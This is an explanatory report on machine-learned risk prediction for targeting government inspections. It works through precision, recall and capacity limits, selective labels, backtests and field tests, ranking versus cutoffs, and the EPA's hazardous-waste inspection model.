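# Machine-learned risk prediction for choosing government inspections: evidence on precision and limited capacity

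## How agencies choose what to inspect, and how a prediction model is scored

Inspection targeting is the choice of which restaurants, factories, homes or tax returns a government agency will check for violations of the law. An agency has to choose because it has far more targets than its staff can inspect. Tax authorities have scored returns by statistical formula for decades. The practice is newer in food safety, housing, workplace safety and environmental protection, where it often relies on machine learning. A computer program identifies which features of a site tend to go with violations in past inspection records, then gives every site a score. Inspectors can then start with the high-scoring sites.

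Most regulators have the budget to inspect only a small part of what they regulate, according to *Risk-based regulation for all* (Ribas and Bermudez, 2022). The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) carried out 30,273 inspections in fiscal year 2025. An OSHA fact sheet archived in 2016 put the number of workplaces under the agency at 7 million. If that still roughly holds, OSHA carried out about one inspection for every 230 workplaces. Inspection capacity can also shrink. OSHA had 846 inspectors in February 2024 and 736 in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026).

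### Choosing without a model

The simplest method is to inspect every plant of a given type on a fixed schedule, such as once a year or once a quarter. A state environmental regulator in India had a prescribed minimum of this kind, and Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014), in *Value of Regulatory Discretion*, ran an experiment with the regulator that raised inspections at a random set of plants to that minimum. The journal version, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), reports that the experiment doubled the inspection rate at those plants but compliance rose only slightly. Duflo and colleagues attribute the small effect to poor targeting, because the extra visits were assigned at random and found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials assigned using their own judgement.

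Those officials visited half of the plants less than once a year, but visited the plants they expected to be dirtiest as often as ten times a year. In simulations, Duflo and colleagues estimate that the officials' choices cut pollution by three times more than the same number of random visits would have. A learned model that beats random selection may therefore still be worse than what an agency already does. There is room to improve on the officials' choices, though, because the same study found that they had poor information about pollution.

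Complaints and accidents prompt many of the remaining inspections. Of OSHA's inspections in 2025, 16,311 (54%) were "unprogrammed", meaning that a worker's complaint, an injury, a death or a referral prompted them. Agencies learn things from complaints that are in no database, but some people complain more than others. *Automated Call for Action* (2026) cites a national Chinese dataset of environmental complaints. Inspectors could not verify about a quarter of them, and the number of complaints varied with local income and internet access. Complaints can also lead inspectors to the wrong place. Ribas and Bermudez observe that when a Brazilian town has a high rate of telecoms complaints, the fault may lie in the regional network.

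Agencies also use rules written by hand. Under OSHA's *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025), a directive in force since May 2025, inspectors choose workplaces largely by the injury figures that employers submit. The list includes workplaces whose rate of serious injuries is rising and is at least twice the national private-sector average, according to Mondaq's *OSHA Issues Updated Guidance on Site-Specific Targeting Inspections*. The directive also provides for random selection among workplaces with suspiciously low rates, to check that employers are reporting honestly.

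Many agencies instead use a scorecard, which adds up points for each risky feature. OECD's *Data-Driven, Information-Enabled Regulatory Delivery* (2021) describes how the Italian region of Lombardy developed one for building sites. Inspectors chose the features and their weights from experience, and set the thresholds through "common sense" discussions. For example, a site's points depended on whether the works cost under €10,000, up to €50,000, up to €100,000, or more.

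### What a learned model changes

In a learned model, the weights are estimated from data rather than chosen by people. The labels record whether the inspector found a violation on each past visit. The predictors come from site records and include such things as the age of a building, the type of business and its earlier offences. A training program searches for the combination of predictors that best reproduces the labels. The agency then uses that combination to calculate a risk score for every site in its records, including those it has never visited. Some scores are meant as probabilities, and a model is well calibrated if these match what inspectors later find, so that about 30% of the sites with a score of 0.3 turn out to be in violation.

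In Lombardy, past inspections contradicted some of the assumptions behind the scorecard's hand-set weights. The OECD team used machine learning to test those assumptions against inspection records from five of the region's eight provincial subdivisions, but nobody used the results to send out inspectors. The cost of the works predicted almost nothing. The scorecard treated a safety supervisor with many sites as a warning sign, on the theory that attention would run thin, but violations were most common where the supervisor had only one site or very few. A firm's past record did predict violations, though its latest inspection result was a weaker guide than its full inspection record.

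A learned model can also be wrong, because its labels are only as good as the inspections behind them. Henderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) describe in *Beyond Ads*, a survey of such algorithms in public policy, how two health inspectors can give the same restaurant very different marks. A model trained on those marks may direct more visits to places where strict inspectors work.

Once every target has a score, the agency can inspect targets in order from the highest score down, or inspect every target above a fixed cutoff. A person usually makes the final decision. At the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), most of the AI systems for tax compliance produce a score or a recommendation, and an official then decides whether to audit, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

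### Precision, recall and the limit that capacity sets

A hypothetical agency oversees 10,000 sites, of which 800 are in violation, a base rate of 8%. Its inspectors can make 500 visits a year, so its capacity, $k$, is 500. $P$ is the number of sites in violation, and $h$ is the number of hits, meaning visits that find the kind of violation the model predicts.

Precision is the share of inspected sites that turn out to be in violation. Inspectors call it the hit rate. When the inspected sites are the $k$ with the highest scores, it is precision at $k$, or $h/k$. Recall is the share of all violators that the inspections find, $h/P$. Multiplying and dividing by $k$ ties the two together:

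$$\text{recall} = \frac{h}{P} = \frac{h}{k}\times\frac{k}{P} = \text{precision at } k \times \frac{k}{P}$$

The number of hits can exceed neither the number of visits nor the number of violators, so $h$ is at most the smaller of $k$ and $P$. Dividing by $P$ gives the recall ceiling:

$$\text{recall} \le \min\left(1, \frac{k}{P}\right)$$

For the invented agency, $k/P$ is 500/800, so no method of choosing inspections can find more than 62.5% of the violators in a year.

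| How the agency chooses | Visits | Hits | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random (on average) | 500 | 40 | 8% | 5% |
| By a model | 500 | 200 | 40% | 25% |
| By perfect prediction | 500 | 500 | 100% | 62.5% |
| By the same model, with twice the visits | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 37.5% |

The model finds five times as many violators as random selection would, but 600 violators still go unvisited. Even perfect prediction would leave 300 unvisited, because the agency can make only 500 visits. With the actual model, 300 of the 500 visits go to sites that were following the rules. Such results are normal when violations are rare. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) gives a hypothetical example in which 5% of homes have lead hazards. A model with 30% precision would be a large improvement on random visits, but 70% of the homes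 it selected would have no lead hazard.

The last row of the table shows the effect of hiring enough inspectors to double capacity from 500 visits to 1,000. The list puts the likeliest violators first, so the violation rate is lower among the next 500 sites. If it is 20%, the extra visits add 100 hits and raise recall from 25% to 37.5%, although the ceiling on recall is now 100%. The agency could have reached the same 300 hits without hiring anybody if a better model had raised precision on the first 500 visits from 40% to 60%. Which option is cheaper will differ from agency to agency. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) studies this comparison and treats capacity as something a government decides, whereas earlier work had taken it as given.

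The first identity also means that recall approaches zero as $k$ does, whatever the precision. After the staff cuts of 2025, one IRS official told GAO that the agency might never deploy a model for ranking tax returns because the programme might have no staff left to do the audits.

Other common measures of a model's quality don't account for capacity and can be badly misleading. Accuracy, the share of all sites that the model classifies correctly, is the worst of them here. If the invented agency treats the model's top 500 sites as violators and the rest as clean, it misclassifies 300 sites in the first group and 600 in the second, for an accuracy of 91%. Classifying all 10,000 sites as clean and inspecting none would give an accuracy of 92%.

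A more defensible measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen violator scores higher than a randomly chosen compliant site. But the AUC also counts how well a model orders sites too far down the list to be inspected, such as those ranked 6,000th and 7,000th. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore recommend choosing models by their precision among the top $k$ sites, with $k$ set to the number the staff can inspect; they mention a team that could inspect about 300 rental buildings a month. *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (2026) builds this limit into the training, which gave better results in its experiments than adjusting an ordinary model's threshold after training. A model that is best for 500 visits may not be best for 2,000. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) concludes that a model is good or bad only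 for a given level of resources, and that setting this level is a political decision.

Precision and recall give every hit the same weight, whether it is a blocked fire exit or a missing poster. Agencies that care about severity need to define a hit more narrowly or use a different unit, as the IRS can by counting dollars. The OECD team found the severity of a violation harder to predict than its likelihood.

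### Selective labels

The table puts the number of violators at 800, but a real agency wouldn't know the total. After a year of following the model, the invented agency would have 200 sites on record as violators, 300 as clean and 9,500 as uninspected. It could calculate its precision from these records, which is 40%, but not its recall, which would be 50% if there were 400 violators in all and 10% if there were 2,000.

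An agency observes outcomes only for the targets it chose to inspect, which is called the selective labels problem. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), which uses bail as its example. A court learns whether a defendant would skip the hearing only if the judge releases the defendant. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), the same problem has been known in medicine as verification bias since at least the 1980s. It arises there because doctors send only some patients for the test that settles the diagnosis.

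One response is to train a model on the inspected sites and use it to estimate outcomes for the rest. This requires assumptions. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) states that without them, the data cannot determine a model's average error over the whole population. The main assumption is that the records include every factor that influenced the choice of sites and is also related to the outcome. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses the problems that arise when the decision-maker had information missing from the data. For example, an inspector might stop at one workshop because she smells solvent from the road, and drive past another whose records look identical. A violation at the first workshop would then be a poor basis for estimating the risk at the second.

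*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) ranks American massage businesses by their likelihood of being fronts for illicit trade. It reports that, in a test on past data, the top 10% of the list contained 52.8% of the known illicit businesses. Each round of testing included about 170 of these and 16,000 businesses of unknown status, so the recall figure leaves out any illicit businesses that had not been detected. If the police tend to catch a particular kind of establishment, the model may be good at finding that kind but miss others.

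Selective labels damage the model as well as its evaluation. An agency that inspects only high-scoring facilities gets new labels only from them, then retrains the model on those labels. Henderson and colleagues describe how this can create a loop in which inspectors keep returning to one facility and never visit another that pollutes more often, so the agency never gets the data to correct the second facility's score. In *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) argue that insurers who investigate only the most suspicious claims can keep a model from ever converging on the truth, and they propose adding some randomness to the selection.

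Random inspections are the cleanest way to estimate how many sites are in violation, because a site's chance of a visit then doesn't depend on its condition. Suppose the hypothetical agency adds 400 visits to sites drawn by lot, and 32 of them are hits. That puts the base rate at 8%, with a margin of error of a little under three percentage points either way. The agency can then estimate that it has between 530 and 1,070 violators, and that the model's 200 hits amount to a recall between about 19% and 37%. These ranges are wide, but the agency had neither estimate before the random visits. The drawback is that most of the 400 visits inconvenience people who had done nothing wrong.

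For years, the IRS's National Research Program has audited a random sample of tax returns, drawn separately within groups of similar taxpayers, to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. The agency has trained its main scoring formula on these audits, not on the ones it targets. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used the random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate other ways of choosing returns. Always auditing the returns with the highest predicted yield brought in good revenue but gave badly skewed estimates of overall non-compliance. Including even a small share of random audits removed much of the skew. The researchers also designed a scheme that gives every return a known chance of an audit, with higher chances for riskier returns. An audited return that had a 1-in-50 chance then counts as 50 returns in the estimate. The scheme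 raised about as much revenue as the alternatives, and its estimates were unbiased, though noisier.

Random samples are nevertheless easy to cut. GAO's June 2024 report *Tax Gap* shows that the IRS sample fell from about 45,000 returns for tax year 2001 to 4,000 for 2021. The IRS drew only 1,500 of those 4,000 from the general population and chose the other 2,500 because their filers were likely to owe a lot. Random audits also miss violations. The IRS estimates that its examiners miss nearly half of what individuals underreport, and correcting for this raises the yearly figure for 2014 to 2016 from $145 billion to $278 billion. A model's recall is therefore usually measured against the violators an inspector would have noticed, even when it is described as recall "of all violators."

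An independent measurement can replace a random sample if it covers every target, inspected or not, as a monitor in every smokestack would. The outcome data then don't depend on which targets were chosen for inspection, and the remaining concern is whether the monitors are accurate.

### Backtests and field tests

A backtest checks a model against past inspections that played no part in its training. Backtests are cheap and quick, and most published results come from them. In a proper backtest, developers train the model on inspections up to some date and test it on later ones. Amarasinghe and colleagues warn against the common practice of splitting records at random, which lets the model train on information from the future and makes it look better than it will be in use.

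Careful handling of dates does not solve the problem of selective labels. If the agency's past visits all followed complaints, a backtest can only rerank sites that somebody had complained about, and its precision figure applies only to that group. A backtest is much more reliable when past visits were chosen at random, because its result then does not depend on anyone's earlier guesses about where to look. Brazil's federal anti-corruption office audited local governments by lottery, and Henderson and colleagues cite a study of those audits in which a model's choices would have caught nearly twice as much corruption.

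An intermediate option is shadow mode, in which the model makes live predictions but the agency doesn't act on them. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a shadow test for rental assistance. In September 2022 the model listed 100 people at risk of homelessness, and 22 of them used homelessness services over the next year, close to the 20% its developers expected. Shadow mode suits that problem because people turn up at a shelter whether or not anyone predicted it. A violation in a kitchen or boiler room stays hidden until someone inspects it, so a shadow test of an inspection model can only check predictions for the sites that the old method picks.

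In a field test, inspectors visit targets that the model chose, and researchers compare the results with those of another method. The comparison is most informative when visits are randomly assigned to the methods and inspectors do not know which method chose each target. An additional group of randomly chosen targets would supply the base rate, which researchers could use to estimate recall. Backtests and field tests of the same model can give very different results. *A Cautionary Tail* (Casey, Wilson and Yokum, 2018) reports both for a model that predicts rat infestations in Washington, D.C. In the backtest, which covered only blocks where residents had asked for help, about 74 of the 100 top-scored blocks had burrows. In the field test, inspectors found burrows at 48 of 100 blocks with scores between 0.5 and 0.9.

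When officials use a model, the results also depend on how they respond to its scores. *Leveraging AI for fine-grained food safety risk forecasting in sparse data conditions* (2026) reports that during a field deployment of a food safety model in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, officials gave places just over a certain score roughly as many inspections as places near the maximum. A backtest that assumed officials would follow the scores closely would have measured a different policy from the one they carried out.

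## Ranking every target or flagging those above a cutoff

The officials in Zhejiang were in effect applying a cutoff, although they could have started with the highest score and worked down. The two methods pick the same sites under some conditions, but under others an agency that uses a cutoff can find about a third fewer violators with the same staff.

### The decision rule with and without a budget

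An agency with unlimited staff could judge each site on its own. Let $p$ be the probability that a site is in violation, $b$ the benefit to the public of finding a violation there, and $c$ the cost of a visit. On average, the visit is worthwhile if

$$p \times b > c, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > \frac{c}{b}$$

The agency should inspect every site whose probability of a violation is above $c/b$, the cost of a visit divided by the value of finding a violation, however many such sites there are. If a visit costs 300 dollars and finding a violation is worth 2,000 dollars, the cutoff is 15%.

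With only $k$ visits, all costing the same, the agency has to compare sites with each other. Suppose it plans to visit a site with a 20% probability of a hit and leave out one with 30%. Swapping them adds 0.1 expected hits at no extra cost. Repeating such swaps until no more improvements are possible leaves the agency with the $k$ highest-scoring sites. *Epistemic Throughput* (2026) proves the same result for the general problem of checking a limited number of records. If $k$ covers every site, as in Chicago's restaurant inspections, the ranking determines only the order of visits.

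The top-$k$ rule is also a cutoff, set at the score of the $k$th site. Its level depends on the number of staff, whereas the first cutoff depends only on costs and benefits. A tight budget has the same effect as a higher cost per visit. If the 500th site has a probability of 25%, an agency that stops there acts as though a visit cost 500 dollars instead of 300. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) uses a similar idea in an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the assumed cost of errors until the cost-based cutoff fits within the resource limit.

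Ranking sites and flagging those above a cutoff select the same sites if the agency knows its capacity and the distribution of scores, and neither changes. An agency that can inspect 500 sites can look up the score of the 500th-ranked site in January, announce that score as the cutoff, and visit the same 500 sites it would have chosen by ranking.

### What a misplaced cutoff costs

The hypothetical agency from the previous section has 10,000 sites, 800 violators and 500 visits. Its violators might lie along the ranking like this:

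| Place in the ranking | Sites | Violators | Share in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 300 | 300 | 138 | 46% |
| 301 to 500 | 200 | 62 | 31% |
| 501 to 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| 1,001 to 1,400 | 400 | 64 | 16% |
| 1,401 to 10,000 | 8,600 | 436 | 5% |

Suppose the agency can now make 500 visits but still uses a cutoff from a year when it had staff for only 300. The cutoff flags 300 sites, and inspectors find 138 violators. The other 200 visits go unused, although inspectors would have found 62 more violators by making them.

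Suppose the agency uses the 15% cutoff from the cost calculation, which flags 1,400 sites. Of these, 364 are in violation, a precision of 26%. If the agency draws 500 of the flagged sites at random, it can expect 130 hits instead of 200. That is slightly fewer than the strict cutoff produced with only 300 visits.

Both results follow from one formula. If a cutoff $t$ flags $n(t)$ sites and $v(t)$ of them are violators, the expected number of hits is

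$$h(t) = \begin{cases} v(t) & \text{if } n(t) \le k \\[4pt] k \times \dfrac{v(t)}{n(t)} & \text{if } n(t) > k \end{cases}$$

*Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources* (Hassanzadeh, Dervovic and colleagues, 2021) derives an equivalent formula for fraud alerts at a bank and proves that the best fixed cutoff is the one expected to flag exactly as many cases as staff can check.

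The loose cutoff reduces the number of hits only because the agency ignores the scores after flagging sites. If inspectors worked through the 1,400 flagged sites from the highest score down, they would get the 200 hits. In practice, they might choose sites by distance or by their own judgement, and could do better or worse than a random draw.

People often choose a cutoff to reach a given recall, or to balance two kinds of error, without asking how many cases the staff can handle. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in services that people request, such as medical screening. In one example, such a cutoff flags the top 40% of 100 people and produces 30 requests. With 40 places, 10 stay empty, and flagging the top 60% would fill them. With 10 places, it is best to flag the top 30%, so that fewer low-value requests take places from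 high-value ones. In a simulation based on sepsis warnings at eight New York hospitals, commonly used cutoffs achieved up to 40% less than the best cutoff. That figure doesn't apply to inspections, because a regulator can visit a site without waiting for a request. Chan and colleagues find that if nobody requests the service without being prompted, the best policy is to fill the places with the people who have the highest scores.

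### How the two methods drift apart

A cutoff that flags the right number of sites in January can flag too many by June if the agency loses inspectors. If it lost 13% of them, as OSHA did between February 2024 and June 2025, it could make only 435 of its 500 visits. Visiting 435 of the 500 flagged sites at random would find 174 violators, and visiting the top 435 would find at least 180. The difference is small, so the case for ranking is weak if capacity only ever changes by this much.

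A ranking helps with the more ordinary problem of closed sites. If 50 of the 500 flagged businesses have shut or have nobody to answer the door, a cutoff leaves 50 visits unused. With a ranking, inspectors can visit businesses 501 to 550 instead and can expect at least ten more hits.

Scores can also drift. If a retrained model scores every site one-fifth higher than before, a fixed cutoff flags more sites, but the order is unchanged, so inspectors who work down the list visit the same 500. However, if violations became rare everywhere, the list would still have a top 500, and an agency that looked only at the order might keep paying for visits that were no longer worth their cost.

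A national cutoff may not match each regional office's capacity. Suppose two offices each have 250 sites above the cutoff, but one has staff for 350 visits and the other for 150. The first office runs out of flagged sites with 100 visits left, while the second leaves 100 flagged sites uninspected. If each office works down a regional ranking instead, they use all 500 visits, but a site in the second region needs a higher score to be inspected. To inspect the 500 highest-scoring sites in the country, the agency would have to move inspectors between offices.

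A full ranking also helps an agency decide how many inspectors to employ. Suppose ten inspectors make 50 visits each and find an average of 20 violators each. An eleventh would take sites 501 to 550. If the violation rate falls steadily down the list, it must be between 20% and 31% there, so the new inspector would find 10 to 15 violators, fewer than the current average of 20. An agency that keeps only a list of flagged sites can't make this estimate because it has discarded the information about sites below the cutoff. The estimate also requires calibrated scores for those sites, not just their order. The agency has few recent inspections of low-scoring sites to check the scores against, so a few test visits below the cutoff would help.

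### The case for cutoffs and bands

A ranking requires all the targets to be available at once, but some targets arrive one by one. A port inspector has to decide whether to inspect a ship before knowing which ships will come later, and a bank has to do the same with payments. A well-placed cutoff loses little in these cases. Hassanzadeh and colleagues simulated cutoffs on past data from more than a million online transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. The best fixed cutoff caught a share of the frauds within five percentage points of what the bank would have caught by picking each day's highest scores in hindsight. A moving cutoff, which depends on how many checks and how much time remain, came within one point.

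The law can also require inspectors to act on a flag. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/16/EC on port State control* (2009) requires each country to inspect every "Priority I" ship that calls at its ports. The system uses hand-made risk profiles based on factors such as a ship's age, type, country of registration and past detentions. This duty makes it possible to hold a country to account for a ship it missed, whereas it is harder to blame an agency for not inspecting a target lower down a ranking.

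Lawmakers still had to allow for limited capacity. Under the Council of the European Union's text of a 2024 amendment, a country complies if it misses no more than 10% of its Priority I ships. If calls by these ships exceed the country's share of Europe's inspections, it may miss up to 40%, provided it carries out its full share. A ship that calls only at night, or too briefly for a proper inspection, does not count as missed if the country records the reason. Countries must prioritize ships that seldom call at EU ports. The amendment took effect on 5 January 2025, and countries have until 6 July 2027 to write it into national law, according to the European Parliament's *Port State control* (2024).

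OSHA's injury-based list, described in the previous section, works similarly but without machine learning. OSHA sets one injury-rate cutoff for manufacturers and another for other employers outside construction. Local offices must inspect every workplace on their lists unless a regional administrator authorises fewer. Software draws workplaces at random in batches, usually of 5 to 50, which each office sizes to suit its staff. An office must normally open an inspection at every workplace in one batch before starting the next. Offices with very different budgets can therefore share the same cutoffs. The drawback is that a factory just above the cutoff has the same chance of a visit as one with several times its injury rate.

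OSHA reports 652 inspections under the programme between April 2023 and December 2024. Inspectors found more violations per visit than in the agency's other planned inspections outside construction, but a similar number of serious ones. OSHA did not compare these results with those from visiting the workplaces with the highest injury rates first, so any loss from choosing at random is unknown.

Cutoffs are also easier to explain. An official can tell an employer that its injury rate was above the limit, and the employer can check. A restaurant's place in a ranking depends on every other restaurant, and it might move from 510th to 490th because 20 others closed. Ribas and Bermudez argue that regulators need simple, explainable methods partly because inspectors have to accept them. Some agencies use several cutoffs to form bands. San Jose sorts rental buildings into tiers, and England's hospital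 regulator sorted its risk scores into bands.

Bands also keep an agency from making too much of tiny differences in scores. If the 500th site scores 0.251 and the 501st scores 0.249, the difference is almost certainly too small to show which is riskier, yet only one gets inspected. Swapping them would lower the agency's expected hits by only 0.002, though the choice may matter much more to the sites' owners.

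As a compromise, the agency could visit the top 300 sites and choose the other 200 at random from the next 700. Of those 700, 162 are in violation, so the agency would expect its 500 visits to find about 184 violators instead of 200. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) measures the tradeoff of a fairer allocation as the precision lost at a fixed capacity. By that measure, the lottery loses three percentage points, from 40% to 37%. In return, the agency treats similar sites alike and gets new labels from further down the list.

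### When uncertain scores reshuffle the ranking

Prediction errors can move an inspection target by more than one place in a ranking. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *The potential and risks of data-driven risk-based inspection for regulatory oversight*, Verspeek (2026) simulated the effect of such errors for the Dutch nuclear regulator. The regulator did not use the thesis's scores to send out inspectors. The simulation covered 128 licences for work with radiation. Each licence holder had a risk score between 0 and 1, built from five components that included finances, past compliance and expertise. In every simulated year, inspectors visited the 20 holders with the highest scores. Verspeek varied the components by up to 20% in either direction and counted the holders who dropped out of the top 20.

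The order changed a lot, but most of those who lost a visit had low or medium risk. In the low-unemployment scenario, the scores were so close together that small errors reordered them. Even so, in many years no holder with a score above 0.4, Verspeek's threshold for high risk, missed an inspection it should have had. High-risk holders missed inspections mainly in the high-unemployment scenario, which raised many scores at once. In several of those years, one or two of them missed an inspection.

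The difference probably comes from where the 20th place falls. When few holders are at high risk, it falls among the medium-risk ones, and swapping one for another makes little difference. When many are at high risk, it falls among them, so some high-risk holders are left out. A cutoff at 0.4 would not solve this, because if it flagged more than 20 holders, someone would still have to choose among them.

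No holder's risk rose out of control over the ten simulated years, partly because the model raises a holder's score for every year without a visit, so holders who are passed over tend to move back up the list. The 20% error is also an assumption, and Verspeek applied it to each component as a whole, without separate errors for individual holders, which may understate the reshuffling. The thesis also gives conflicting accounts of 2020, when unemployment jumped. One chapter reports a peak in missed high-risk inspections and another reports a sharp fall, so the general pattern is more reliable than the result for any one year.

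In the simulation, better data and extra inspections both reduced the number of high-risk holders missed, while reserving some visits for randomly chosen holders increased it. But the simulation never used the results of the random visits to re-estimate the model, so it counted the additional misses and left out much of the value of random inspections.

### Visits of unequal cost

The top-$k$ rule assumes that every visit takes the same effort and every hit is worth the same. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) describes a plain cap on the number of cases as the most common arrangement in practice. If some visits take longer, the agency should instead rank sites by expected benefit per unit of cost:

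$$\frac{p_i \times b_i}{c_i}$$

where $i$ stands for a particular site. Suppose a chemical plant has a 60% probability of violation and takes three days to inspect, while three workshops have a 30% probability each and take a day each. By probability alone, the plant comes first. But three days at the workshops would produce 0.9 expected hits, against 0.6 at the plant. If a violation at the plant would do ten times as much harm, the plant moves back to the top. An agency can build such differences into $b_i$ by counting injuries prevented, as researchers have done for OSHA.

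This ranking can leave a few days at the end of the year that are too short for the next inspection on the list. The loss can't exceed the expected benefit of that one inspection, which is trivial for an agency that makes hundreds of visits. Ignoring how long visits take can be more serious. Verspeek points out that the simulation's fixed number of inspections may be too high in years when mostly large or complex licence holders rank highest. Inspectors could then run out of time before they reached the 20th name.

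## Hazardous waste inspections at the US Environmental Protection Agency

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has backtested one inspection model, tested it in the field and used it nationally. In early field test results, inspectors found severe violations at 40% of the sites the model selected, against 22% of the sites the agency selected.

### The sites and who inspects them

The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 governs hazardous waste from production to treatment or disposal. The model covers the biggest producers, known as large quantity generators. These sites produce at least 1,000 kilograms of hazardous waste in a month, or more than one kilogram of acute hazardous waste, an especially dangerous kind.

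Under the EPA's standard plan, inspectors visit 20% of these generators each year, so that they reach all of them within five years. *Evaluation of Trends in Resource Conservation and Recovery Act State-Level Enforcement Data* (2026), a report by the agency's inspector general, reports that inspectors visited 5,499 of 6,827 generators, or 81%, between 2020 and 2024. The pandemic reduced inspections early in that period. The report omits California, where records were missing, and generators that did not exceed the waste thresholds in both of the last two reporting rounds.

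States led 88% of the inspections, the EPA led 8%, and the two worked jointly on the other 4%.

How much a ranking can achieve depends on how many generators a state already visits. Fifteen of the 38 states and territories on the standard plan visited every generator at least once. A model there can change only the order of visits and which sites get a second one. Another 15 states had the EPA's permission to follow a different plan for at least part of the period, and they visited 65% of their generators. Illinois visited 48% and Connecticut 36%. In those states, a better ranking could send inspectors to violators that would otherwise go more than five years without a visit.

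Repeat visits also leave room to choose different sites. Inspectors made 8,800 visits to about 5,450 generators, so roughly 3,350 were return visits, while about 1,300 other generators received no visit. Many of the return visits may have been sensible, since past violators are good candidates for inspection. The unvisited generators were also mostly small, and the inspected ones produced about 94% of the waste. In Kansas, however, inspectors visited 82% of the state's generators but missed the largest, so the sites they visited produced only 8% of its hazardous waste.

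### Building the model

Data Science for Social Good, a fellowship programme, built an early prototype with the EPA to predict whether an inspection would find any violation, which is known at the time of the visit. The fellows also considered predicting formal enforcement actions, which would have picked out the more serious cases. But such an action comes a year and a half after the inspection on average, so many recent violators would have counted as clean in the training data. About 30% of inspections found a violation, and 26% of those led to formal enforcement.

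The fellows projected that the prototype model would raise pollution reductions from enforcement from 340,000 tons a year to 960,000. With their figures of 1,500 inspections a year and 3,000 tons per formal action, that implies a hit rate of about 82%. However, they tested the model on past inspections, so it was picking the most likely violators from sites that inspectors had already chosen to visit.

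The University of Chicago's Energy & Environment Lab (E&E Lab), which has worked with the EPA since 2015, built the model used in the field. Its director, Michael Greenstone, also co-authored the Indian inspection experiment described earlier. *Using Predictive Analytics to Improve Inspection Targeting* (Greenstone 2018) describes the risk score as the likelihood that an inspection will find a severe violation, but does not define "severe". The nearest official category is the "significant noncomplier", a site that has exposed or nearly exposed people or the environment to hazardous waste, repeatedly breaks the rules, or departs substantially from its permit or the law.

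The predictors came from 15 years of government records, much of which the EPA had kept in separate systems. They included each site's location, industry, and history of inspections and enforcement under the hazardous waste law and other laws such as the Clean Air Act. Greenstone reports tens of thousands of variables, while Meckel (2019), in *Are Inspections Going to Waste?*, reports nearly 10,000. EPA staff also told the prototype's fellows that sites that had understated their waste in the past might be more likely to break the rules later, so the fellows calculated a predictor of whether a site had done so.

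The model is a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Each tree sorts sites using yes-or-no questions. In Greenstone's example, the questions are whether inspectors visited the site in the last year, whether it broke the rules in the last five years, and whether it shipped more than 5 tons of waste. The training algorithm selects the questions that best separate past violators from other sites.

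A single tree tends to fit chance patterns in the data. A random forest therefore grows hundreds of trees, each from a different random sample of past inspections, and considers only a random subset of the predictors each time it splits the data. The trees' errors differ, so averaging their predictions partly cancels the errors out. If 300 of 500 trees classify a site as a violator, for instance, its score might be 0.6.

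For the backtest, the lab trained the model on records from 2000 to 2013, scored facilities for 2014, and compared the scores with what inspectors found that year. Greenstone reports that the number of severe violations detected was 50% higher with the model than with the EPA's usual targeting. Meckel gives the same figure and describes the exercise as a simulation that replaces the agency's choices with sites the model rated as high-risk. As in the prototype's test, the lab could check the model's choices only among sites that inspectors had visited.

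### The field test

The backtest did not convince regulators, according to E&E Lab, so the researchers proposed a field test. The EPA and the model each picked their top sites from all large quantity generators eligible for inspection in a given year. Meckel describes a test lasting several years in which each side chose half of the facilities to inspect.

As Greenstone and Meckel describe the test, each method produced its own list of sites, with no random assignment. This is a reasonable way to learn which list contains more violators. But neither researcher reports how many sites inspectors visited, what happened when both methods selected the same site, or whether inspectors knew which method had selected a site.

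More visits make the result more precise. With 100 visits per method, hit rates of 22% and 40% would be compatible with a true relative gain of about 17% to 180%. With 500 visits per method, the range would be about 50% to 120%. With fewer than about 50 visits per method, a test could barely have ruled out chance.

How researchers count sites that appear on both lists can also change the headline figure a good deal. Suppose the agency and the model each list 100 sites, 20 sites are on both lists, and inspectors find severe violations at ten of those 20. If the shared sites count for both methods, the hit rates are 22% for the agency and 40% for the model. If the researchers drop them, the agency has 12 hits from 80 sites (15%) and the model has 30 from 80 (37.5%). With the same inspection results, the model's relative gain rises from 82% to 150%.

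Whether inspectors know how a factory was chosen matters because they use discretion in judging the severity of violations. An inspector who knew that a computer had picked a factory might search it more thoroughly, or might want to prove the computer wrong.

### Reconciling the published gains

The researchers and their partners have published several different figures for the gain. The abstract of the research paper, *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?*, has the lowest figures. The 82% figure appears in *Increasing Inspection Efficiency using Machine Learning*, an early E&E Lab project page, and in *The Robot Made Me Do It*, the research network J-PAL's 2026 description of a follow-up trial.

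| Source | Date | Gain in backtest | Gain in field test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenstone | October 2018 | 50% | 80% (preliminary) |
| Meckel | September 2019 | 50% | Not given |
| E&E Lab | Undated | Not given | 82% ("to date") |
| J-PAL | Winter 2026 | Not given | 82% |
| *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?* | Undated | 46% | 79% |

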